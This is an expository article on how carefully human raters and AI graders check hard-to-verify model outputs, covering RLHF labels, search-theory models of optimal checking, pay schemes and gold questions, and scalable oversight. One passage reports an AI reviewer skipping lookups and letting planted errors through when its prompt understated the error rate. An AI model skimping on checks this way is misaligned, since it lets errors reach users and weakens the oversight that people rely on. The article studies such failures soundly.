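# How carefully human and AI evaluators check complex model outputs

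## What checking an AI output involves, and what counts as effort

Companies that build AI systems rely on evaluators to judge outputs such as a chatbot's answer, a change to a program or a long research report. An evaluator may be a person, usually called a rater, or another AI model. Developers use the verdicts to train their models and to decide which outputs to accept. Many outputs are hard to verify, meaning that finding their errors takes substantial work. Effort is the time, attention or computation that an evaluator spends on that work. It differs from ability, which is what the evaluator could find by trying.

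An AI model might draft a one-page business brief on three companies, giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of each. A reader can trace all nine figures to the quarterly reports that the companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive such a draft, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One analyst compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it through, finds it good and finishes in six minutes.

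Checking a single figure takes several small steps. The analyst opens the right company's filing, finds the income statement, picks the column for the quarter rather than the year to date, and compares the digits. To check an operating margin, the analyst also divides operating income by revenue. Each step can go wrong, and for a later experiment Lijo planted corresponding errors: a figure from an earlier period, a year-to-date total, another company's number, transposed digits, and a margin computed from the wrong line. A number taken from another company appears twice in the brief. The other errors look much like correct figures, so an analyst who reads only the brief would see little sign of them.

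If the draft is right, both analysts approve it, and a manager who sees only the approvals cannot tell which of them opened a filing.

### From verdict to training signal

Verdicts like these also train AI models. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into a few steps:

1. A developer takes a language model that can already follow instructions and has it write two answers to the same prompt. A rater reads both and marks the better one, often on a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly reduce the mark to a plain win for one side. That record is a preference label.
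2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on a large collection of labels. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, and training pushes the number up for answers that raters chose and down for answers that they passed over.
3. The first model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No rater needs to read these new answers.

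The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, set it out. If the reward model gives two answers the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}.$$

When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, each should win half the time, and a gap of 2.2 means that the higher-scoring answer should win about nine times in ten. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels. Either way, each data point contains a prompt, two answers and the winner, but no record of how the rater chose it, so a label that took six minutes counts as much as one that took 34.

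AI graders, models that judge the output of other models, now do part of the raters' work. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a reward model built on human labels, as *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) recounts, and researchers later used a strong model's comparisons in place of human ones. Lambert dates the change to models of GPT-4's generation, which were the first to grade with reasonable consistency, and notes that they cost much less than human raters. Graders that follow a rubric, a written list of criteria, began as an evaluation tool, but developers now also use their scores as rewards, as a team at Meta did in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026).

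AI evaluators also check outputs that would take a person a long time to check. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a judge model rates a long research report on each item of a rubric, and the combined rating is used in training. People still compare reports, but earlier in the process, to teach another model which rubrics to write. Software teams also use AI reviewers that must approve a code change before it joins the main program. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied this setting in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*.

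Models and people can also share the checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built a model that searches the web and rates whether a sentence is accurate. It was right on 87.7% of sentences, while human raters averaged 75.1%. But on sentences where the model's confidence was low, the human raters' majority vote was more accurate. The researchers therefore used the model's ratings when its confidence was high and sent the other sentences to people.

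### Ability, bias and effort

Suppose the brief reports a margin computed from net income instead of operating income, and a rater approves it. Raters could make this mistake for different reasons, but the dataset would end up with the same wrong label each time. One rater may lack the ability to catch the error because they don't know the difference between the two kinds of income, and an afternoon with the filing would not help. Another may prefer one kind of answer whatever its content. Lambert lists several such biases in preference data, including biases towards long answers, certain formatting, a good opening, and agreement with what the user already believes. A third rater may know accounting and have no particular bias, but never have opened the filing.

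A little arithmetic shows why more labels of the same kind do not settle the matter. Liu and colleagues model a rater who treats some items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Write $p$ for the chance that a careful rater prefers the better answer and $\eta$ for the share of items that get careful treatment. The better answer then wins with probability

$$\eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.6$, this comes to 74%. The better answer would also win 74% of the time if every rater worked carefully but only 74% of them could see that it was better. Liu and colleagues give both exhaustion and lack of expertise as reasons for poor labels, and they model both as a coin flip. They also point out that preference data usually have no true label to compare with, because careful people can legitimately prefer different answers.

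Modeling careless rating as a coin flip probably understates the harm. A rater who skips the filings may well judge the answer by its length and tone instead. Low effort then looks like bias in the data, and the errors no longer average out across raters. If every hurried rater leans towards the longer answer, adding raters only makes the wrong label look more certain.

To tell whether an evaluator's mistakes come from ability, bias or effort, researchers need outputs whose errors they already know, usually because they planted them. To test ability, they give the evaluator the relevant evidence and ask for a verdict. To test for bias, they keep the content fixed and change the presentation, for instance by swapping the order of two answers or padding one of them. To test effort, they keep the content and the evaluator fixed and vary the reasons to check carefully, by changing the pay, the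 consequences of a miss, or what the evaluator believes about the error rate.

Lijo did the last of these with an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, on briefs like the one above. The reviewer had a tool that showed one line of one company's statement per call. Of the 40 briefs, 30% contained a planted error. When the prompt stated that rate truthfully, the reviewer made at least one lookup in every review, and no wrong figure remained. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure remained in nine briefs. The model and the drafts were the same in both cases, so a lack of ability cannot explain the difference.

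The reviewer did not simply become more lenient about what it had seen. Lijo also ran a version that repeated the 3% claim with a warning to treat it as unverified. Across all three versions, all 20 reviews that opened a line exposing the error corrected it, and all 16 misses came from reviews that never opened such a line. The separation is clear, but it comes from a single model whose prompt specified how much a lookup and a miss would each count against it. The result is evidence that the method works, but it is not direct evidence about people.

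Planted errors have an advantage over natural ones, because the answer key for natural errors can be wrong. Shen and colleagues used automated tests to label 90 AI-written code changes as correct or incorrect, then rechecked the labels by hand and with AI models, and reversed 11 of them.

### Measures of effort

Nobody can observe effort directly. Researchers record traces of it, and each kind of trace misleads in its own way.

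Time on task is the easiest measure of effort to collect, but a fast expert may be careful, and a slow rater may be distracted or away from the desk. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled the sentiment of tweets, and the median gap between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. The gaps looked nearly identical whether all three annotators agreed on a tweet or all three differed. Practice may explain part of the speed-up, but the annotators also gave longer runs of the same label as the work went on and confused negative with neutral more often in the late batches, so the speed-up may not be harmless. These results may not carry over to a report that takes an hour to read, since a tweet takes only seconds.

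*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded which words raters read by blurring the text of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, so that raters had to uncover the words with the mouse. It collected three ratings for each pair. Raters who disagreed with each other read more slowly (338 milliseconds a word) than those who agreed (315). Re-reading a section was associated with agreement, while going back and forth between the two answers was associated with disagreement. The share of words uncovered was nearly the same in both groups (58% and 57%). Raters often skipped the ends of answers, especially the end of the answer they rejected.

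Slow reading in these data may well reflect a hard choice more than a diligent rater. The measure of rating quality is also agreement, and two people who both stop halfway through an answer can agree and both be wrong. For the brief with nine figures, reading traces would show almost nothing about whether an analyst had checked it, because an analyst can read every word twice without checking anything.

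Counting the sources an evaluator opens is a more direct measure of checking. Nine lookups cover the whole brief, and Lijo's software logged each one. But a person can open a filing without reading it, or open the wrong one, and evaluators who make the same number of lookups can differ in skill. When allowed only one lookup, the AI reviewer chose the line with the error 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random pick. The detection curve, which is search theory's term for how much a given amount of searching finds, therefore depends on who is searching.

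Counting the tests a reviewer runs is the obvious way to measure effort in checking code, but the count may include tests that can't detect the fault. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose faulty code changes that passed their benchmark's original tests and failed stricter ones. A reviewer who reran the original tests would have spent effort by this measure without learning anything new about the code.

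AI graders leave a fuller log than people do, recording every tool call and every token (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). Recent Claude models also have an effort setting with several levels. It influences how much the model reasons, writes and uses tools, but it does not fix a token budget, so Shen and colleagues used the logs to check that the setting had changed what the reviewer did. They ran each of the 90 code changes at low, medium and high effort, so differences in difficulty between the changes cannot account for differences between the levels. This design measures the total effect of the setting on the verdict, but it does not show how the setting produced that effect. A high token count does not show this either, because a model can use tokens to trace a bug or to elaborate on a verdict it reached in the first few lines. Comparing counts between models is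 harder still, since a thousand tokens from a small model may not represent the same amount of checking as a thousand from a large one.

### Scalable oversight

This matters more as AI output gets harder to check, which is the concern of scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines whether an overseer with limited resources can still evaluate and steer a more capable system. Most proposals give the evaluator AI help, such as a critic that points out flaws or a debate between two models. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses such a protocol in production, and they expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human review long before its difficulty does. Help with checking improves a verdict only if the evaluator uses it. An assistant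 that set the right line of the filing beside each figure in the brief would save the careful analyst most of those 34 minutes, but it wouldn't help the other analyst unless that analyst read the lines. Evaluators may also rely on the help instead of checking for themselves. When Jain and colleagues showed raters only search results and quoted evidence, the raters became more accurate on sentences that were hard for the AI, but when the display included the AI's own label, explanation and confidence, they relied too much on the AI.

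## Theory: how much checking is worth a checker's time

Whether an analyst opens the filings may depend on a trade-off. Checking takes time now, but an escaped error, one still in the output when checking ends, takes up somebody's time later. Lijo builds a small model of this trade-off using search theory that Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. In some cases the best choice in the model is not to check at all, even though none of its checkers are lazy.

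### The break-even error rate

A draft contains an error with probability $q$. If there is one, the checker needs $k$ minutes on average to find it, and is no closer to finding it after ten fruitless minutes than at the start. The chance of having found it after $V$ minutes is then

$$1-e^{-V/k}.$$

On the detection curve with $k=5$, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors, ten minutes finds 86% and fifteen finds 95%, so each additional five minutes finds fewer new errors.

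An error that the checker finds takes $R$ minutes to repair. An escaped error costs $c$ minutes, which is more than $R$. The checker chooses $V$ to minimize the expected total:

$$V+q\left[(1-e^{-V/k})R+e^{-V/k}c\right].$$

Suppose the checker has already spent $V$ minutes and is deciding whether to go on. The chance that the draft contains an error they have missed so far is $qe^{-V/k}$. They find such errors at a rate of $1/k$ per minute, and each find saves $c-R$ minutes. More checking therefore pays as long as

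$$\frac{q\,e^{-V/k}\,(c-R)}{k}>1.$$

Setting $V=0$ shows when it pays to start. The error rate must exceed

$$q^*=\frac{k}{c-R},$$

which is the break-even error rate. Above it, the checker should continue until a further minute saves exactly one minute, and that happens at

$$V^*=k\ln\frac{q}{q^*}.$$

Lijo's example has $k=5$, $R=10$ and $c=600$, so a missed error takes ten hours to sort out. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 5/590, or 0.85%. If one draft in ten contains an error, the best checking time is about 12 minutes. Each draft then takes about 18 minutes on average, including repairs and the errors still missed, compared with 60 minutes with no checking.

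### When someone else pays for the miss

In practice the checker often bears only part of $c$. Suppose the same analyst would lose 30 minutes over an escaped error, and a client or colleague would lose the other 570. The analyst's break-even error rate rises to 5/20, or 25%. The actual rate of 10% is well below that, so it is rational for the analyst not to check, and every error escapes.

The first minute of checking would find an error in about 2% of drafts and save the analyst 20 minutes each time, an average of 22 seconds per draft. The analyst loses an expected three minutes per draft by approving everything, compared with more than 13 by doing the 12-minute check. But approving everything raises the total time lost by everyone from 18 minutes per draft to 60.

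The analyst in this example knows the true error rate and has the skill to find the errors. A reminder to be careful would change none of the numbers, though a manager who saw the results would probably blame carelessness. Paid raters may be a more extreme case, since a wrong preference label has no consequences for the rater unless a pay scheme or an audit imposes them.

### What a better system changes

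When we put the best checking time, $V^*$, into the detection curve, the share of drafts that go out with an error is $qe^{-V^*/k}$, which simplifies to $q^*$. This share does not depend on the system's error rate, $q$. The table shows the calculation for the two analysts.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time, $c=600$ | Escaped errors | Best checking time, $c=30$ | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
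| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% | 0.9 min | 25% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | none | 10% |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 0.85% | none | 3% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | none | 1% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

For the analyst with 600 minutes at stake, a system that errs in 1% of drafts instead of 30% saves 17 minutes of checking per draft, but the client still receives as many wrong briefs. Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves $2.3k$ minutes, which is 11.5 minutes here. The client receives fewer wrong briefs only once the system is so good that the analyst stops checking.

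Easier checking does reduce undetected errors. If a tool halved the search time to 2.5 minutes, the break-even error rate and the rate of undetected errors would both fall to 0.42%. The best checking time would fall from 12 minutes to 8 at a 10% error rate. At a 1% error rate, it would rise from under one minute to two, because checks that had barely been worth making would become more worthwhile.

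The same formula gives less encouraging results for outputs that are hard to verify. Suppose a new system errs in 3% of drafts instead of 10%, but its remaining errors are subtler and take ten minutes to find instead of five. The break-even error rate doubles to 1.7%, so twice as many errors escape even though the system is better. As errors take longer to find, the optimal checking time per draft first rises and then falls. With a 10% error rate and ten hours at stake, it peaks at about 22 minutes and reaches zero when an error takes 59 minutes to find, so the checker should approve a long report unread if finding one mistake would take an hour.

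A checker also has to know $q$ before deciding to stop, and can learn it only by checking. Lijo calculates that roughly $3/q^*$ drafts must pass an audit without an error before the checker can be 95% confident that $q$ is below the break-even rate $q^*$. That is 352 drafts in the ten-hour example and 11 for the analyst who stands to lose only 30 minutes.

### The cost of over-trust

So far the checker has known the error rate. Over-trust means believing that it is lower than it is. Suppose a checker believes that the rate is $q/m$. They check for $k\ln m$ fewer minutes, and the share of escaped errors rises from $q^*$ to $mq^*$. Each extra escape costs $c-R$ minutes more than a repair would have. Since $q^*$ equals $k/(c-R)$, the extra escapes cost $k(m-1)$ minutes per draft, and subtracting the time saved on checking leaves a net loss of

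$$k\,(m-1-\ln m).$$

If the error rate is again 10% but a checker with ten hours at stake believes it is 1%, the checker spends less than a minute on each draft instead of 12, and 8.5% of drafts go out wrong instead of 0.85%. The extra errors lose 45 minutes per draft and the shorter check saves 11.5, so the net loss is 33.5 minutes. The formula holds as long as the checker still does some checking. If the believed rate falls below break-even, the checker stops checking and misses every error, so trusting the drafts even more adds no further loss.

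Overestimating the error rate does much less harm than underestimating it. A checker who overestimates it tenfold wastes $1.4k$ minutes (seven in this example) but lets fewer errors through.

Over-trust and low personal stakes are hard to tell apart because both lead to quick approvals and many missed errors. Publishing the true error rate would help a checker who over-trusts the system, but not one who has little to lose. Lijo applies this to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task that it handled badly. They finished sooner than the control group and were wrong more often, which could be due to either over-trust or low stakes. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the stakes or by telling participants the error rate.

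### What depends on the shape of the curve

The exponential curve suits a search that never runs out of places to look. That may be close to the truth for a long report, but it is wrong for a brief with nine figures, where a checker who has looked up all nine is finished and should miss nothing. Lijo also tried two Weibull curves, one where errors get harder to find as checking goes on and one where they get easier. With both curves, the logarithmic rule for checking time failed and the rate of escaped errors varied with $q$.

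The model also assumes that the checker commits to a checking time in advance. If the checker stops at the first error, escapes come to 0.84% when 2% of drafts contain an error, 0.77% when 10% do, and 0.60% when 30% do. Slightly more errors therefore get through when the system produces fewer flawed drafts, so the result that escapes stay level is at best approximate.

For any detection curve, the value of another minute of checking is proportional to the believed error rate, so a checker who thinks errors are rarer never does better by checking longer. Over-trust can therefore make work faster and worse, but it cannot improve work while speeding it up. Lijo's proof also implies a ceiling on sensible effort. Checking saves at most $q(c-R)$ minutes on average, so nobody should spend longer than that. With a 10% error rate, the ceiling is 59 minutes for a checker with ten hours at stake and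 two minutes for one with half an hour. The ceiling holds for any detection curve, so the case for under-checking when stakes are low does not depend on a particular one.

The theory also assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, and that the checker never raises a false alarm. Lijo has tested only the prediction about how checking changes with the believed error rate, and only on an AI reviewer, which mostly checked either everything or nothing. A further prediction, that the errors people let through will stay level as systems improve, is still untested.

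### Choosing whether to do the work at all

In Lijo's model, the checker always receives a draft. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, also let the worker choose whether to use AI. The worker can do the task by hand, approve the AI's result without checking it, or check the result first. When a check finds an error, the worker redoes the task and may fail at it. The rule for starting to check has the same form as Lijo's. The chance of an AI error, times the value of catching one, times the rate at which the first bit of effort finds errors, must exceed the burden of that effort.

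In the example that Huang and colleagues use throughout, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A success is worth 14 units more than a failure to the worker and 26 units more to the employer, and the employer gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight the worker does. If a worker who can hardly detect AI errors would spend 2 units of effort doing the task by hand, handing it to the AI saves that effort but lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. Handing over is rational for the worker, who loses 1.4 units and saves 2, but the employer loses 2.6 units and saves only 0.6.

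A better AI can lower the success rate. Suppose another worker with the same weakness loses 1 unit by doing the task by hand. With the 65% AI, handing the task over would lose 1.4 units, so the worker keeps it and succeeds 75% of the time. When the AI improves to 70%, handing the task over loses only 0.7 units, so the worker switches and the success rate falls to 70%. In Lijo's model, such an improvement could not hurt, because the checker had no better method to give up.

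The switch is sudden because the worker's payoff is linear in the share of tasks handed over, so the best share is either none or all. Huang and colleagues show that an extra penalty for heavy reliance makes the switch more gradual but doesn't remove the harm. Workers who overestimate the AI delegate as if it had improved, but the output is no better. A tight time limit can also lead workers to delegate without checking, because it leaves no time to do the task by hand.

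The records of one clinician, who diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI, illustrate how data could fill in the model. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases alone and in 39.5% with the AI, and took about a third less time with it. The AI alone matched them in 36.8%. In the model's terms, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. This example is not presented as a test of the theory, and the clinician with the AI matched the experts in only one more case than the AI alone.

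A rater who grades finished answers has no such task to hand over, so Lijo's simpler model fits rating better. But a rater who gives the grading itself to a chatbot does face the choice that Huang and colleagues describe.

### The mental cost of checking

In both models, the checker can weigh the effort of checking in advance. Survey researchers have long assumed less deliberate calculation. Satisficing is Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough, and in 1991 Jon Krosnick used it to explain poor survey answers. To answer a question well, respondents must work out what it means, search their memory, form a judgment and fit that judgment to the options. Those who find this too much may do each step less thoroughly, or skip the memory search and judgment and choose something that looks reasonable. They may take the first acceptable option, agree with any statement they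 are given, or give every item the same rating. Krosnick expected more of this when questions are hard and when respondents are less able or poorly motivated.

Satisficing theory also describes what people do instead of checking. In Lijo's model an unchecked draft passes, whereas a satisficing rater still gives a verdict, using a shortcut that may favor the first answer or the one that sounds agreeable. However, Krosnick was writing about opinion surveys, and the theory has no formula for when a rater will start to take shortcuts.

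Rational inattention, a theory from economics, gives a way to measure how much information a checker takes in. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) models decision makers who receive everything they know through a channel of limited capacity, using Claude Shannon's measure of information. Many later models replace the fixed limit with a penalty for each unit of information that a person's choice draws from the evidence, and the person maximizes the expected payoff minus that penalty. By this measure, a rater who approves everything has taken in no information, however long they spent looking at the screen.

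Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, applies the idea to preference labels. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in value between two answers that a rater would see after full deliberation. The log-odds of choosing the better answer are then

$$\eta+\beta\Delta,$$

where $\beta$ is the inverse of the price of information for that pair, and $\eta$ collects habits and first impressions, such as a lean towards one position on the screen. Xing treats the formula as a working approximation suggested by the theory, since the strict derivation holds only under narrower conditions.

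With $\eta=0$ and $\beta=1$, raters pick the better answer 88% of the time when the true difference between two answers is 2. If the decisive evidence is buried in a long filing and $\beta$ falls to 0.1, they pick it 55% of the time. They also pick it 55% of the time when the difference is in plain view but is only 0.2. Xing describes the buried case as hard because the difference is hidden, and the other as hard because the answers are close. The labels look the same in both cases, but the hidden difference is ten times as large.

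Under rational inattention, people also choose what to look at, whereas Lijo's checker chooses only how long to look. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) gives the example of a person who must pick the right label for an item from about a thousand. Checking only a few can be rational, because finding the right label may not be worth the effort of considering them all. A shortlist from an AI system lets the person focus on the likely candidates.

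This kind of help can make decisions worse. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyzes advice that arrives before a person decides how much to investigate. The advice provides information, but it also changes how much the person goes on to find out. Depending on the decision and how much effort investigating takes, the final choice can be worse on average than it would have been without advice, not counting the effort saved. The person may still prefer to have the advice because it saves them effort.

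The weak point of rational inattention is that nobody can directly observe how much effort attention takes, and almost any pattern of neglect fits some set of assumptions about that effort. Evidence for the theory has to come from changing how hard it is to check, or from a separate measure of attention such as response time.

### More outputs than reviewers can check

A team can also fall behind when every member checks carefully. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for the share of outputs that a workforce can check. Let $a$ be the share of checking that software can do mechanically, $H$ the reviewing hours available, $\ell$ the human hours that each output would need without software, and $N$ the number of outputs. The checked share is

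$$\min\left\{1,\; a+(1-a)\frac{H}{\ell N}\right\}.$$

In Gan's example, software handles 20% of checking, and reviewers have half the hours needed for the rest. The checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If AI doubles the number of outputs and nobody hires more reviewers, the checked share falls to 40%. Where software can do all the checking, the number of outputs doesn't affect the share.

The formula counts outputs as checked or unchecked, but reviewers can also check everything less thoroughly. Lijo's detection curve can be used to compare the two approaches. Suppose a team has 12 minutes for each draft, 10% of drafts contain an error, and the number of drafts then doubles while the team's total time stays the same. If the team checks half the drafts for 12 minutes each and sends out the rest unchecked, 5.5% of all drafts go out with an error. If it checks every draft for six minutes,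 3.0% do. Checking every draft works better here because reviewers find errors faster in the first few minutes than later on. It would work worse than checking half if a reviewer needed ten minutes just to understand a draft.

Review at the machine learning conference ICLR may have changed in this way. Gan reports that reviews have kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper, but have become shorter since 2022, while reviewers' stated confidence has fallen. We cannot tell from these records whether the reviews also became less accurate. There is firmer evidence from patent offices. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of examiners who were given less time per application when they were promoted. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

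When reviewers can see warning signs, they can spend their time on the riskiest outputs. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team in which each minute of review also delays the tasks waiting behind it. Reviewers check an output only when its apparent risk passes a threshold, which rises as the queue grows. In Lijo's example, if each minute of checking also delayed other tasks by two minutes, the break-even risk would triple to 2.5%. Congestion therefore lets more errors escape, as lower stakes do.

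The total number of errors can rise even as the error rate falls. Naito considers an agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals rise by half. For example, an agency that wrongly approved 20 of 1,000 applications would now wrongly approve 30 of 3,000. Lijo's result also implies that volume matters. While careful checkers still check, they let errors through at a constant rate per draft, so three times as many drafts means three times as many missed errors.

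Naito expects hiring to bring only temporary relief if the review workload keeps growing at a compound rate. If it grew by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers would delay overload by 2.6 years. The growth rate is an assumption, and Naito has not measured the capacity of any real institution. An overloaded institution would also have trouble noticing the problem from its own records, because they contain only the errors its reviewers found.

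## Theory: paying people for care that cannot be seen

Raters seldom suffer from the errors they let through, so a company that wants careful labels has to give them another reason to check. It cannot pay for care directly, because it sees only the label. If it paid by the minute, a rater could leave the page open without working. Economists call this moral hazard and study it with principal-agent models, in which a buyer (the principal) announces a pay rule and a worker (the agent) then decides how hard to work.

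In many such models, the buyer eventually sees a result that depends on the work, such as a sales figure. Preference labels give the buyer less evidence of care, since an unexpected label may only reflect a difference of taste. Liu and colleagues point out that developers also mix many raters' labels with data from other sources before training, which makes it nearly impossible to trace the finished model's quality to one rater.

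The buyer therefore has to pay for a proxy for care. It can compare a rater's labels with known answers, an expert's opinion, the rater's own earlier labels or other raters' labels. Raters may find an easier way to score well on each of these comparisons than checking carefully.

### Gold questions and the size of the bonus

A gold question is an item with a known answer, hidden among ordinary items to test a rater. Suppose a company hides ten of them in a batch of comparisons and pays a bonus for getting at least eight right. A rater who guesses passes 5.5% of the time, while a careful rater who is right on 90% of items passes 93% of the time. If $B$ is the bonus and $C$ is the cost to the rater of working carefully, care pays when

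$$B\,(P_{\text{careful}}-P_{\text{guess}})>C.$$

The rater cannot tell which items are gold, so $C$ covers careful work on the whole batch. The bonus must exceed $1.14C$. If that work takes $20 worth of effort, a bonus of $23 is enough.

Suppose the items are so hard that even a careful rater is right only 60% of the time. That rater passes 17% of the time, and the bonus must exceed about nine times $C$, or $178. The company's average cost per careful batch rises much less, from about $21 to $30, because it seldom pays the bonus. But careful raters miss the bonus in five batches out of six, and most people would want extra pay to accept that risk.

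If the company lowers the pass mark to six, the bonus needs to be only 3.9 times $C$, but the average bill rises to about $49 because careful raters earn the bonus far more often. Adding gold questions works better. With 100 of them and a pass mark of 56, a bonus of about 1.5 times $C$ is enough, but somebody must first establish the right answers to 100 hard questions.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two criteria for choosing gold questions. The answers should be nearly certain, because a question that divides careful people evenly cannot distinguish a thoughtful rater from one who answers at random. The questions should also resemble the ordinary items, so that raters treat both the same way. The researchers find candidates by running a reward model over unlabeled pairs and keeping those where its predicted preference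 is furthest from 50%. Human experts can then filter the list. On most of the six datasets tested, the reward model agreed with the human label more than 90% of the time among the 10% of pairs where it was most certain. The researchers suggest using a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, because a small set is easier for raters to attack.

They also ran an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. It compared gold questions chosen this way with items that contained an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. For each type, the researchers compared raters who got every test item right with those who missed at least one, using their accuracy on the remaining items. The gap between the groups was larger with the realistic gold questions, so these are better for screening raters. The experiment gives weaker evidence that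 gold questions make raters more careful, because a rater who is better at judging answers would do well on both the gold questions and the rest.

For outputs that are hard to verify, the two criteria conflict. When a reward model is very certain about a pair, a quick look may be enough to judge it, so a rater could skim every item, pass the test and still miss a wrong operating margin in a business brief. An error planted in an otherwise plausible brief would have a certain answer and still take work to find. But somebody has to plant it, and the item then tests error-finding more than preference.

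### Checking raters when opinions differ

Without known answers, a company can ask an expert to relabel some of a rater's items. Liu and colleagues analyze this with their coin-flip model, in which $\eta$ is the share of items that a rater treats carefully. The rater and the expert then agree with probability

$$\frac{1+\bar c\,\eta}{2},$$

where $\bar c$ measures how clear the items are to both of them. For a single item, it is $4(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12)$, with $p$ and $p_e$ the chances that a careful rater and the expert prefer the first answer.

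If a fully careful rater and the expert would each choose the first answer 95% of the time, they agree on 90.5% of items, while a rater who flips a coin agrees with the expert on 50%. About ten items are enough to tell the two raters apart with a 5% chance of error either way. If the careful rater and the expert would each choose the first answer only 60% of the time, they agree on 52% of items, and telling the careful rater from the coin flipper takes nearly 7,000 items.

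Real preference data often contain close calls. Liu and colleagues calculated the minimum number of checks any test would need on four public datasets, even if the expert knew the true preference probabilities. On three of them, reducing errors to a reasonable level took between 100 and 500 checked items per rater. A rater might label 1,000 items a week, so weekly checks on this scale would take up much of an expert's time. A company that could afford these checks could have the experts label the data instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

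Liu and colleagues propose showing some items to the same rater twice. A careful rater should usually give the same label again, even on a matter of taste. If $\delta$ is the chance that a careful rater's second label is no better than a coin flip, the two labels match with probability

$$\frac{1+(1-\delta)\eta}{2}.$$

With $\delta=0.02$, a rater who is always careful gives a repeated item the same label 99% of the time, compared with 89% for one who is careful on 80% of items. About 50 repeated items can be enough to tell the two apart. The test needs no expert, and disagreements between people do not affect it.

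The test's weakness is the assumption that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, and so is one who gives both copies to a chatbot that returns the same verdict. A rater may also remember the item. Liu and colleagues took the preference probabilities from real datasets but simulated the raters' behavior, so their comparison does not show how many careless people the test would catch.

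### A bonus or proportional pay

Once the company has a test, it can pay a fixed bonus for passing or pay in proportion to the share of checks passed. Liu and colleagues compare each scheme with an ideal in which the company could observe care directly. Let $n$ be the number of checked items and $I$ the amount of information that each check gives about the rater's care. For large $n$, the company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks in proportion to

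$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}}\ \text{ with a bonus,}\qquad \frac{1}{I\,n}\ \text{ with proportional pay.}$$

Quadrupling the number of checks therefore cuts the loss to a quarter under proportional pay, but only to a little under half with a bonus. No other pay rule improves faster than proportional pay as checks are added, though another rule could give a smaller loss for a given number of checks.

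Bonuses improve slowly because raters adjust to them. Suppose a test has 100 gold questions and a pass mark of 80, and the bonus is worth twice the effort of full care. A careful rater with 90% accuracy would almost never fail, so they can relax. If effort is proportional to the share of items checked carefully, the rater does best by guessing on about 7% of them, and still collects the bonus more than 98% of the time. The company can raise the pass mark to recover the lost effort, but then careful raters fail more often by bad luck.

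In ordinary statistics, the chance of misjudging someone falls exponentially as the number of checks grows. Liu, Cai and colleagues proved that the slower bonus rate also holds for a broad class of tests, because the rater's effort moves towards the pass mark. Earlier work had found an exponential rate for workers who choose from a fixed list of effort levels, such as careful or careless, and so cannot reduce their effort slightly.

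These results assume that raters dislike risk and know the pay rule, and that the company knows how much money would compensate them for their effort. If raters didn't mind risk, a single check would be enough in theory, provided pay depended on it steeply enough. In the close-call example, where full care raises agreement with the expert only from 50% to 52%, pay would have to be $1,000 higher for full agreement than for none to make $20 of effort worthwhile. For the careful rater to earn $20 on average, the base pay would have to be minus $500.

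### Why vigilance costs more as AI improves

Raters increasingly start from an AI's answer and decide whether to correct it. *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (Bastani and Cachon, 2025) shows that keeping a person in this role vigilant becomes more expensive as the AI improves.

Suppose a careful check costs the reviewer $1 of effort and finds 90% of errors, and the employer pays a bonus only for a caught error. If 10% of the AI's drafts contain an error, the check finds one 9% of the time, so the bonus must exceed about $11 to make checking worthwhile. The minimum bonus rises tenfold each time the error rate falls tenfold, to about $111 at an error rate of 1% and $1,111 at 0.1%.

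In this example, the employer's average cost stays at about $1 per draft because bonuses become rarer as they grow. But at the lowest error rate, the reviewer would check about 1,100 drafts between payments, and the employer would need proof that each reported error was real and made by the AI.

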